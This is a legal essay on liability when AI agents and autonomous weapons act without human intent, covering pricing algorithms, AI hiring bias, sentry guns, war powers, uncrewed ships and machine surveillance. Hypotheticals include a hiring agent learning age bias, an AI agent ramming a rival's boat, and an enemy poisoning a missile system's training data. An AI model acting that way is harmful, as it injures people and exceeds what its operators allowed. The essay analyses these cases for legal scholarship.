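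California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses share. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which still requires a meeting of minds. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The coercion provision doesn't require an agreement, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) says it creates legal uncertainty. An earlier draft would have covered some companies that merely should have known certain facts about the algorithm, according to the California Assembly, but legislators narrowed the bill.

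AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Claimants still have to prove the conspiracy later, but they can first demand the other side's documents and logs. Two rival shops whose own agents learn to avoid price wars are probably safe under all of these rules, because they have neither conspired nor coerced anyone.

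### Hiring tools that nobody designed to discriminate

In US employment law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. It generally requires a discriminatory purpose, and knowing that a decision will disadvantage a protected group is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for government jobs. Legislators must have known that the law would mostly benefit men, but that effect was not their reason for passing it.

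Disparate impact covers practices that affect groups unequally and that the employer cannot justify. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores, which excluded many Black workers, and it could not show that these requirements were related to job performance. The workers did not have to prove that the company meant to exclude them.

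Some automated hiring is straightforward disparate treatment. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. But suppose an employer asks an AI agent to find applicants who resemble its best recent hires. The agent shortlists 80 of the 200 applicants under 40 and only 40 of the 200 older ones, because it has learned to prefer recent graduates. Nobody at the company wanted fewer older staff, so a claim of disparate treatment will probably fail. A disparate impact claim would start from the difference in shortlisting rates, and the employer would have to explain why a recent degree matters for the job.

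Investigators could resubmit the same applications with only the graduation year changed, much like the behavioural test for functional intent. If the agent's decisions changed, that would show it was responding to the graduation year. This would strengthen the disparate impact claim, but it wouldn't show that the employer had a discriminatory purpose.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software company Workday. He says he received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

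Workday argued that it was not the employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court answered that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday was acting as the employers' agent and therefore counted as an "employer" under the discrimination statutes. The agent in this theory is Workday the company, not its software. Employers had given the company part of the job of rejecting applicants, so it took on the legal duty attached to that job.

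Mobley needs the agency theory to avoid suing more than 100 employers separately, and he needs disparate impact because otherwise he would have to show that someone meant to exclude him. In May 2025, the court let him notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that the court treated the alleged screening as one uniform policy that applied to all of them.

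In January 2026, Workday challenged the age claim by arguing that the federal age discrimination statute protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing Mobley's case had rejected it in 2017. Ruling on a later version of the complaint, the court dismissed another plaintiff's race claim but allowed allegations that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). No court appears to have decided yet whether Workday's tools discriminated.

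### Whether the effects-based rules stay available

Mobley has since lost the support of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. The EEOC had backed him early in the case, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

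The order doesn't repeal disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases and more from states and individuals. Fewer federal cases would hurt applicants, because unequal effects are hard to see from outside. Mobley knew only about his own rejections, whereas a federal agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

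Competition law also has an effects-based test, the rule of reason, but courts apply it only after they find an agreement. Customers therefore have no claim under section 1 if two pricing agents learn on their own to keep prices high, whereas older applicants may have a claim if a hiring agent learns to reject them, even though nobody wanted that result. *Gibson* narrows the section 1 test further for companies that share a vendor. If the courts or Congress eliminated disparate-impact liability, applicants rejected by an AI agent would be in much the same position as customers who had overpaid.

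### The case for requiring agreement or purpose

Parallel pricing often results from competition. A petrol station that matches a discount across the road is competing, and a rule against matching prices would punish it. In 1962 the antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued that courts would also have no sensible remedy, since they can't order a firm to set its prices as if it had no rivals.

A rule based on effects also needs a benchmark for judging prices. Fish and colleagues could call $1.79 too high because they had written the formula for demand. Riemer and colleagues, who want companies to certify AI agents before using them for market decisions, accept that nobody can directly measure whether a price is too high in a real market, where demand is unknown. They also accept that prices can be high for reasons unrelated to collusion, so relying on effects alone risks penalising lawful conduct.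 Tran and Yu's results make that risk more concrete, because many of their agents overcharged without any strategy towards their rivals.

Another objection is that it seems unfair to punish a machine's owner for something that a human manager may legally do. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is hard for people to sustain, and that it isn't hard for AI agents. This is too strong, since the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested also failed to sustain collusion once there were five of them. But Turner's objection is weaker for AI agents, because a court can order a company to stop showing its agent a rival's prices, whereas it can't order a manager to forget them. Bichler and colleagues found that withholding those prices can make a large difference. Such an order might hurt customers, though, if it prevented the agent from matching a rival's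 discount.

In discrimination law, the president's order argues that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes employers to hire by race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. An employer that adjusts an AI agent's scores until every group passes at the same rate could also be committing disparate treatment. But the employer can also tell the agent to ignore graduation years for everyone, which requires no decision about anyone's race or age.

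## War or policing: when a machine's use of force belongs to an armed conflict

Companies usually escape liability for price-fixing if there was no agreement between them. But some rule on killing always applies to a state whose weapon shoots someone. If a missing purpose means the shot wasn't an act of war, the rules on policing govern it, and they permit far fewer killings.

The sentry gun, which watches a strip of ground through cameras and heat sensors, best tests the line between war and policing. South Korea has placed sentry robots along its border with the North. A sentry gun can operate as an autonomous weapon, which selects and fires at targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

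### Who may be killed, and when

Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier without warning, even one who is asleep, eating or walking away. The main exceptions are enemies who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Soldiers may not target civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. But an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

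Under human rights law, whether force is lawful depends on the threat a person poses, whichever side the person is on. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, explains that the police may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, though lawyers argue about the exact limits. The state must also plan its operations to avoid deaths, give its officers equipment that lets them use less force, and investigate when someone dies. Cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus indicate that guards may not shoot a person merely for entering a forbidden area and ignoring a warning.

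The closest thing to a ruling on an automatic border gun concerns East Germany, which mounted tripwire-triggered fragmentation mines on its border fence. Many people believed they were automatic guns. A former head of the border troops later defended the mines, arguing that they stood in marked military zones behind high fences and that everyone knew the danger. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that the border regime flagrantly violated human rights. It objected to the mines' "automatic and indiscriminate effect" and to the guards' categorical orders to "annihilate border violators".

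A modern sentry gun could avoid the first objection by telling a fugitive from a deer, but it would still face the second. A gun that correctly recognised everyone who crossed and shot them all would be more accurate than a mine but just as unlawful.

### Can a border gun start a war?

Suppose the gun guards an ordinary border in peacetime and kills three of the neighbouring country's border guards because nobody limited its range properly. If this starts an international armed conflict (one between states), soldiers on both sides become lawful targets.

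Most scholars think that the law of armed conflict applies to fighting between states however short or limited it is, so three deaths could be enough. Brehm nevertheless argues that the gun has not started a war, because there must also be *animus belligerendi*, the intent to wage war. People acting for the state must carry out the force, and there must be a direct causal link between the force and the state's intent to fight another state. A government's orders to its forces normally reveal that intent. A pilot who bombs the wrong side of a border by mistake therefore doesn't start an armed conflict, and neither does a lieutenant who attacks without authority. The ICRC took this view in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, though some scholars dispute it.

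Brehm then compares the gun to a mine, drawing on work by the legal scholar Djemila Carron. In Carron's view, laying a mine does not start a conflict because the mine has not yet hurt anyone. When it explodes months later, the link to the state's intent may be too remote. A sentry gun similarly separates the human decision from the harm. Brehm concludes that a gun cannot start a war "on its own" if nobody deployed it to fight one. Human rights law still governs the deaths of the three guards, and the shooting may also breach the UN Charter's ban on force between states.

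The comparison with a mine is less convincing if the state knew what the gun would do. Suppose engineers warn the defence ministry that the gun will fire at anyone in a green uniform, and that the neighbour's guards wear green and patrol within range every night, but the ministry switches it on anyway. Nobody there wants a war, but switching on a weapon they know will shoot another state's guards is very close to deciding to shoot them. Like Boonen's fallback price in *Quoine*, the gun's settings would be evidence of what the people behind it had in mind.

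An ICRC paper from 2008 seems to contradict Brehm. Radin and Coats (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*, quote its statement that an international conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other, "regardless of the reasons or intensity of this confrontation". But a state's reason for using force is different from its intention to use force. A state that invades another is at war whether it wants oil or prestige, but it doesn't follow that a software fault can put a state at war when it hasn't decided to use force at all.

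A better objection is that the guards may need the protection of the law of armed conflict. Some lawyers think this law applies as soon as there is someone for the Geneva Conventions to protect, such as a captured soldier. Suppose the surviving guards cross the border to disable the gun, and the other side captures two of them. In an armed conflict, they would normally be prisoners of war, and their captors could not prosecute them just for fighting. Outside an armed conflict, they would be armed foreigners who crossed a border illegally. Brehm's approach gives the guards more protection from being shot, but possibly less after capture.

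The neighbouring state also doesn't have to wait for the results of an investigation. Carron accepts that a state under fire may justifiably presume that the attack was deliberate. If its army then shells the base that controls the gun, people have deliberately used force against another state, which supplies the intent that was missing when the gun fired. A malfunction that doesn't legally start a war can therefore still lead to one. Whether it does may depend on how quickly the first state contacts its neighbour, admits the fault and switches the gun off.

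### Armed groups with few people and many machines

To decide whether violence involving an armed group is an armed conflict, courts consider how organised the group is and how intense the violence is. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set this test in its 1995 *Tadić* decision, which requires "protracted armed violence" and at least one organised armed group. A riot and a single bombing by a lone extremist both fail the test, so they are matters for the police.

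Courts judge both organisation and intensity from a range of signs, none of them essential. Signs that a group is organised include a command structure, discipline, supply lines, and the ability to speak for all its members and apply the law of armed conflict. Signs of intensity include casualties, destruction, the number of people who have fled, the weapons used and how far the fighting has spread.

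Radin and Coats, then at the US Naval War College, asked how these tests apply when an armed group relies heavily on autonomous weapons. Machines don't need food, barracks or pay, and they can replace the fighters at a roadblock, so the group needs fewer people and fewer layers of command. Radin and Coats don't think this simpler structure matters in itself, because a simple group can obey the law at least as well as a complicated one.

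Five people in a warehouse with thousands of small armed drones are harder to classify. They might cause as much destruction as an army and be fully able to follow the laws of war. But the law requires a collective that can be a party to a conflict, and its drafters probably did not have a group of five in mind. If the five qualify, the organisation test would exclude very few groups; otherwise, the government would have to fight thousands of armed drones under rules written for arresting criminals.

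A group might also delegate so much that it no longer qualifies as organised. Its leaders must have enough control to be able to comply with the law. Suppose they routinely release drones for weeks at a time and can't recall them when a battlefield fills up with refugees. If this happens throughout the group, and the drones can't adapt by themselves, Radin and Coats think the group may lack that ability. In an armed conflict, the government may target members of an organised group because of their membership. Awkwardly, a group could therefore in theory keep its members under the more protective rules of policing by giving up control of its weapons.

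The two sides' machines may mostly destroy each other. Courts have not said whether a wrecked drone counts for less than a dead fighter when they measure the intensity of fighting. If it counts the same, a battle between cheap, replaceable drones could trigger rules that allow people to be killed. Radin and Coats point out that human life matters more than property under the law of armed conflict, which is a good reason to give the drones less weight.

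### Combat and policing during the same war

An armed conflict does not turn every use of force into combat. Soldiers also run checkpoints, guard prisoners and stop looters, and policing is the default category for such work. The rules on combat cover only force with a belligerent nexus, designed to help one side by harming the other. (Lawyers call such fighting "hostilities", a word with its own meaning in US war powers law.)

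Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, whether someone is taking part in combat depends on the design of the operation, so a conscript who switches on a front-line gun while thinking only about going home is still taking part. Brehm frames the test more in terms of the individual, asking whether a human activated the weapon "with conduct of hostilities in mind". The two approaches will usually give the same result if a court looks at the orders and the gun's position and settings, which show the operation's purpose whatever the operator was thinking.

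In *Kunarac* (2002), the Yugoslavia tribunal used a related list of factors to decide whether crimes were closely enough connected to a conflict to be war crimes. The judges considered whether the perpetrator was a combatant, whether the victim was a non-combatant, whether the victim belonged to the opposing side, whether the act served the goal of a military campaign, and whether it formed part of the perpetrator's official duties. No single factor is decisive. The connection is looser than a belligerent nexus, because a guard who tortures a prisoner of war commits a war crime without engaging in combat.

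A gun is not a combatant and has no official duties, so a court would presumably apply those two factors to the people who deployed it. The table shows the same gun in three locations during a war between two states.

| | Front line | Detention camp | Power plant far from the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the gun | To stop enemy troops advancing | To stop prisoners escaping | To keep out thieves and trespassers |
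| Typical target | Enemy soldier | Captured enemy soldier climbing the fence | Local man stealing copper cable |
| *Kunarac* factors | Most present, but the victim is a combatant | Most present, though the link to a military campaign is weaker | Few or none |
| Belligerent nexus | Yes | No | No |
| Rules on the shot | Combat | Policing, plus the special rules on prisoners | Policing |
| What would change the answer | The front moves away and villagers return | Enemy troops attack the camp to free the prisoners | Enemy saboteurs attack the plant |

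An unlawful killing at the camp could be a war crime even though guarding the fence is not combat. The last row is the difficult one for a machine, because the rules that apply to the gun may change while its position and software stay the same.

One proposal is to program the gun to follow the stricter rules of human rights law whenever it is unclear which law applies. Brehm doubts that anyone can encode a whole body of law in a weapon, and notes that human rights law is not stricter on every point. It may allow force against anyone when absolutely necessary, whereas the law of armed conflict bans direct attacks on some people however great the need. Brehm concludes that people must stay close enough to the weapon to notice when the situation's legal classification changes and be able to adjust the operation in time.

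Some lawyers, and the ICRC in its 2009 guidance, also consider how much control the state has over the place and the circumstances, because more control weakens the military case for killing someone the state could arrest. But most experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting thought the main question was the target's status, function or conduct, so that an enemy soldier remains a lawful target anywhere.

This second view undermines the usual argument for sentry guns, which is that they can safely guard an empty, fenced and closely watched zone. Guards can often make an arrest in a zone with fences, floodlights and thousands of soldiers nearby. An engineer at Samsung, which developed a gun for the Korean border, said that "when you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy", but the people who have crossed the Korean zone include North Korean defectors and, once, a South Korean civilian.

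### One attack or many

Suppose a soldier activates the front-line gun on Monday. By Thursday the front has moved 30 kilometres away, and the gun shoots a man looting an abandoned shop. Whether that shot is combat depends partly on whether the attack happened when the soldier activated the gun or when it fired.

The main treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle whether activating the gun launches one long attack or each shot is a separate one. If it is one long attack, the soldier's purpose on Monday can supply the belligerent nexus for everything the gun does afterwards. Brehm worries that an attack could then cover a huge area and a long period, with nobody knowing in advance how many people the weapon will shoot or in what circumstances. If each shot is a separate attack, Thursday's needs its own connection to the war, and shooting a looter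 doesn't harm the enemy. The treaty's drafters reportedly took a similar approach to mines, treating an attack as occurring whenever a mine directly endangers someone. Applying this approach strictly to autonomous weapons would require so much human control over each use of force that the weapons would have little point.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper, combines the two. It treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but one that begins when a human activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. On this approach, the soldier should have considered on Monday that looters might come on Thursday, or set the gun to switch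 itself off on Tuesday.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the user cannot finish checking a target when activating the weapon. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the actual person or object they are about to hit. Knowing on Monday that rocket launchers are military targets doesn't establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor on Thursday is a rocket launcher. For Sari, verification includes gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally and confirming that the weapon will hit that target. The operator does some of this before activation, and the machine may have to do the rest.

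The ICRC and Sari both treat each engagement separately, which suits a test based on what the force is for. Neither is discussing the line between combat and policing here, though, and the ICRC paper leaves policing aside altogether. If force had a real wartime purpose on Monday, that shouldn't make the shooting of a looter three days later combat.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. Under such a treaty, the gun could not lawfully shoot even an enemy soldier by itself. States have not agreed to one. Sari reports that a United Nations expert group was still working on how to define autonomous weapons in June 2026. Its chair's draft of 5 June describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It excludes weapons whose specific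 target or group of targets people have already determined.

### People whom a machine shoots abroad

If the rules of policing apply to a shooting, the victim's family may want to take the state to a human rights court. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which mainly means its territory. Customary law also requires states to respect the right to life, but the family can't bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on the basis of custom alone.

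The European Court's older decisions are hard to reconcile. In *Banković* (2001), it held that NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia did not bring the victims within the jurisdiction of the states that carried it out. Six years later, it treated people killed by fire from Turkish helicopters near the Iranian border as within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of exactly where they had been. In *Jaloud* (2014), it held that the treaty applied to the Netherlands over a death at a checkpoint in Iraq that Dutch soldiers were not staffing, because the Netherlands had taken on responsibility for security in the area.

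*Jaloud* would help the family of someone killed by a sentry gun at a foreign checkpoint, because the state can have jurisdiction without a soldier on the spot. A weapon that roams over territory the state doesn't control is a harder case. The lawyer Nils Melzer argues that a state with enough power over someone to carry out a targeted killing must respect that person's right to life. But he is writing about victims the state has individually selected. Brehm points out that an autonomous weapon may strike whoever matches a pattern, so nobody has chosen the victim as an individual. Frederik Rosén bases jurisdiction on a drone's ability to watch people closely and strike at once, but this argument is also weaker if no human is watching.

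Brehm still thinks the treaties should apply, because a state has a strong form of control over people within range of such a weapon. They live under the threat of a machine whose rules they don't know and which they may be unable to escape. If the treaties didn't apply, a state would have fewer duties the less attention it paid to whom it was killing. Brehm's view seems right, because requiring a human to have picked out the victim would reward the kind of delegation that makes mistakes more likely.

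More recent law has moved unevenly in this direction. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state's duties extend to people abroad whose lives its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court excluded most of the active fighting from Russia's jurisdiction because of the "context of chaos". But in July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it held that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine. A planned deployment of autonomous weapons looks more like policy than chaos, so the later ruling should help people harmed by such weapons.

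### When a state's machine wrongly thinks it is under attack

Some governments may want machines that can respond to an attack faster than people can. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means that a state breaks the law if it fires because it mistakenly believes it is under attack, however careful it was.

States have not always taken it literally. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for harm caused by a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might be excusable when a state has to react immediately.

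A machine can't be honest or dishonest, so this standard has to apply to the people who built, tested and deployed it. Three hypothetical accidents illustrate this, each involving a coastal missile system that a country has installed to fire by itself when it detects an attack.

Suppose a state's system mistakes a neighbouring country's cargo plane for a bomber and shoots it down. Under strict liability, the state is responsible. Under a reasonableness standard, it has a defence if it trained the system on good data and tested it under realistic conditions. The state should have to prove this, because it has the records. It would also have to explain how the tests could have been realistic if the system couldn't recognise a cargo plane.

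In another scenario, a hostile government secretly corrupts the training data, and the system sinks a third country's ferry. If the sabotage came before the final tests, careful testing might have revealed it. If it came afterwards, the owner could plead *force majeure*, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control, unless it contributed to the situation or accepted the risk. The saboteur may also be responsible for the sinking, especially if it could foresee that the system would fire at something.

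In the last accident, a patrol drone uses a laser to measure its distance from a foreign drone. The foreign drone classifies the laser as a sign of an attack and fires a warning shot, and the first drone fires a missile back. Each drone has done what its designers wanted, but no human on either side meant to use force that day. A decade ago this might have seemed a freak event. Now that many states are building such systems, a reasonable state would test its own against an opponent's, so both governments are probably at fault.

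Reasonableness is a sensible standard for these cases, but a weak one if it requires only what most armies already do. When an error can start a war, a reasonable state should also have friendly hackers attack the system and demand a very high success rate before it lets the system decide whether to fire.

### When a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters

Once a war has begun, armies may attack but must distinguish fighters from civilians. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a base with a gun that detects armed people who approach at night and ignore warnings. Villagers fleeing a nearby attack walk through the fields towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the gun identifies them as a threat.

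In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look at the group. They wrongly confirm that it is hostile, and the commander approves the shooting. Pacholska thinks an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, so the state is not responsible if its forces also took every feasible precaution. Some scholars disagree, because the treaty states the basic duty without mentioning intent. Pacholska relies partly on a claims commission's 2005 decision about the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but saw no evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct.

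In the other version, the gun fires without human approval. Pacholska readily holds the state responsible, because the commander failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and a commander's conduct counts as the state's. Nobody has to prove what the commander intended, because a state is responsible for any breach of its obligations that the law attributes to it.

The villagers die in both versions, but the state is responsible only when no human looked, because its duty is to take care, not to guarantee the result. This gives armies a reason to keep a sentry who glances at a screen and agrees with the machine, which would formally satisfy the rule but protect very few villagers. A tribunal would need to ask whether the sentry had the time and information to reject the machine's decision.

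### From a mistake to a war crime

Convicting the commander personally is much harder. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that a person could be guilty of a war crime for using such a weapon either with the intent to attack protected people or knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. But the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which include being aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

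These differences can decide whether the commander at the base is guilty of a war crime. A commander who never considered that villagers might come that way was at worst negligent and has committed no war crime. One who had heard that refugees sometimes crossed the fields, but left the gun on because the base was short of sentries, was probably reckless, so the result could depend on which court heard the case. If refugees had come every night that week and the gun had fired at them each time, the commander knew it would fire at them again. A commander who set the gun to treat every villager as a fighter intended it to fire at villagers.

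Bo and colleagues identify two further gaps. International law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attacks, and failing to take precautions is not a crime in itself. These gaps matter more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because the typical human failing with an autonomous weapon is to release it without knowing enough about what it will hit. In Pacholska's second version, the state would owe reparations for that failing, while the commander might face only military discipline.

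A war crime requires an armed conflict, so if Brehm is right, nobody commits one when a peacetime border gun kills three guards. Ordinary criminal law still applies. After reunification, German courts convicted former East German leaders of intentional homicide over deaths at the border, including deaths caused by mines, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld those convictions in 2001. The leaders had approved a system whose purpose was to stop people from crossing, and they knew how it did so, although they had not chosen the victims or set off the mines.

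## Legal definitions that assume a human actor

Some legal definitions assume that a human is present. If a machine replaces the human, an act can fall outside the definition even though everyone's purpose is known. For example, a president who orders a drone strike on a boat clearly intends it, but the strike may fall outside the law that limits such attacks if that law applies only when American troops are in danger.

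### "Hostilities" with nobody in danger

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends US forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president then has 60 days to get Congress's approval or stop. The Resolution does not define "hostilities".

In March 2011 the US joined an air campaign against the Libyan government, and it continued past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, which expired on 20 May. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He argued that the operation was limited in its mission, danger to US forces, risk of escalation and military means. Americans mostly supplied intelligence and refuelling, though they also attacked air defences and carried out some strikes with Predator drones. There were no American casualties and no active exchanges of fire.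 Koh also pointed out that the limit applies when a president introduces forces "into hostilities", and inferred that Congress had mainly worried about the safety of US troops.

But the House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution wrote in 1973 that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was "somewhat broader in scope". When Senator Richard Lugar asked whether US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya, Koh answered in *Questions for the Record* (2011) that under international law they were. It is hard to see how there could be an armed conflict in Libya without hostilities, if "hostilities" is the broader term. *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (Chesney, 2011) identified this as the argument Koh struggled with. Koh replied that the committee had never made clear what it meant by either term.

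The Trump administration made a blunter version of this argument in 2025. On 2 September the US military killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean allegedly carrying drugs. At least 13 more attacks followed before the 60 days were up, and the death toll passed 60, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that even at its broadest the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from unmanned aircraft launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hurt any Americans.

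Koh conceded that his conclusion might have been different if any of his four limits had been missing. He contrasted Libya with the 1999 Kosovo campaign, in which NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties. If danger to Americans is the only test, a president could use drones for all 14,000 sorties without needing Congress's approval.

The best reply relies on the Resolution's stated purpose, which is to apply the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president to entering hostilities. A strike can start a war even when the pilot is safe, because a government that can't reach the drone can still retaliate against an embassy.

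According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, presidents have also tried to avoid the limit by treating each strike as a separate event that ends almost as soon as it begins. The sentry gun raised the same question of whether to count one attack or many.

None of these weapons was an AI agent. People flew the drones remotely and decided what to hit. An agent would make the argument about danger slightly stronger, because there would no longer be even a remote pilot. A president's lawyers might also argue that software is not part of the "Armed Forces", but that argument would be weak, since the officers who release the agent are. But agents would weaken the rest of Koh's case. He could promise a limited mission with little risk of escalation because people controlled each strike. A president who releases agents that pick their own targets would find it harder to promise either.

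### Ships without a crew

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly as a ship commanded by a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". On a literal reading, an uncrewed patrol boat is not a warship. Warships may board ships suspected of piracy on the high seas, and on the traditional view only warships may carry out attacks at sea in wartime.

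The crew requirement goes back to a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships. States had agreed decades earlier to abolish privateering, in which private captains fought under a government licence, and they wanted every armed ship to answer to a government. Sailors who steer a boat from a naval base achieve that aim as well as sailors on deck do, and the Convention does not expressly require the crew to be on board.

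This reply is weaker for a vessel run by an AI agent. If nobody steers it for weeks, the people ashore are closer to a maintenance team than a crew, and software can't be subject to military discipline. An officer who can still recall the vessel arguably keeps it under a government's control, but if the vessel is out of contact, it barely meets either requirement.

Governments can sometimes avoid the question. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a small American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The Pentagon demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days later. The Convention also gives immunity on the high seas to ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. This rule doesn't mention a crew, but it applies only to a "ship", which the Convention doesn't define.

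The definition of piracy is harder to apply to a vessel with nobody aboard, because the Convention limits piracy to acts committed "for private ends by the crew or the passengers" of a private ship or aircraft. Suppose a gang on land steers an empty speedboat full of explosives towards a tanker and demands a ransom. The gang is acting for private ends, but the speedboat has no passengers, and the only people who could count as its crew are on land. If this is not piracy, foreign navies do not have the special right to seize the boat on the high seas and bring the gang to trial.

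On a functional reading, whoever steers the boat is its crew. The Convention gives this reading some support, because it defines a pirate ship by the intentions of the people "in dominant control", wherever they are, and treats intentionally facilitating piracy as piracy. However, both provisions refer back to the basic definition, so they don't remove its requirement that the "crew or the passengers" commit the act.

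States have solved part of the problem with a different rule. In 1985, hijackers boarded the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* as passengers and seized it for political reasons. The seizure fitted the piracy definition badly, partly because piracy on the high seas normally requires an attack on another ship. A 1988 treaty therefore covers "any person" who unlawfully and intentionally seizes a ship by force. The gang's members could be guilty under such a rule without being anyone's crew, but the treaty does not give every navy the power to seize their boat.

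Suppose a fishing company's AI agent rams a rival's boat to protect the catch, and nobody at the company steered the vessel or wanted a collision. Treating the remote operator as crew doesn't cover this case because there is no operator, and the 1988 treaty doesn't cover it because it requires intent.

### Information that no employee has read

Older US Defense Department rules counted information as collected only when it had been "received for use by an employee" of an intelligence component, according to a staff handbook quoted by The Intercept (2014). This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, under which an agency that copies a person's emails onto its servers has collected them. An official told C4ISRNET (2016) that the narrower definition let agencies hold information about Americans indefinitely, as long as nobody analysed it.

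The department closed most of this gap itself in August 2016, when it redefined collection as occurring "upon receipt" (Department of Defense fact sheet, 2016). The time limits on keeping the data now start when the data reaches the agency's systems, even if no employee ever opens it.

According to Defense One (2016), the new manual's definition of collection excludes information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system". This exclusion makes sense for a machine that only forwards traffic, but an AI agent can read an email in a moment and write "planning to leave his wife, short of money" in a file without keeping the email. The department could then say that it never collected the email. The better reading is that it collected the information in the note, since an analyst can learn most of the email's content from it.

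US courts face a similar question when a company's software finds illegal images. The software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file and compares it with the hashes of known images. Under the private search doctrine, the police don't need a warrant to repeat a private party's search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments, and an investigator opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this went beyond Google's search, because no Google employee had looked at those files. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) had accepted warrantless viewing after a match, partly because a match makes it almost certain what the file contains.

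The absence of a human reader helped the agencies under the old collection rule but helped the defendant in *Wilson*. An AI agent that describes images would not fit neatly into either side's reasoning. It reveals more about a file than a hash does, so it is closer to a human viewer. But its description of an image it has never seen before can be wrong, which weakens the near-certainty argument.

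A federal court in Kansas recently had less difficulty with a machine reader. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represented himself. A court order required any party that "intends to submit" confidential documents to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards first. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive, gave OpenAI's Codex access to the folder, and told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded."

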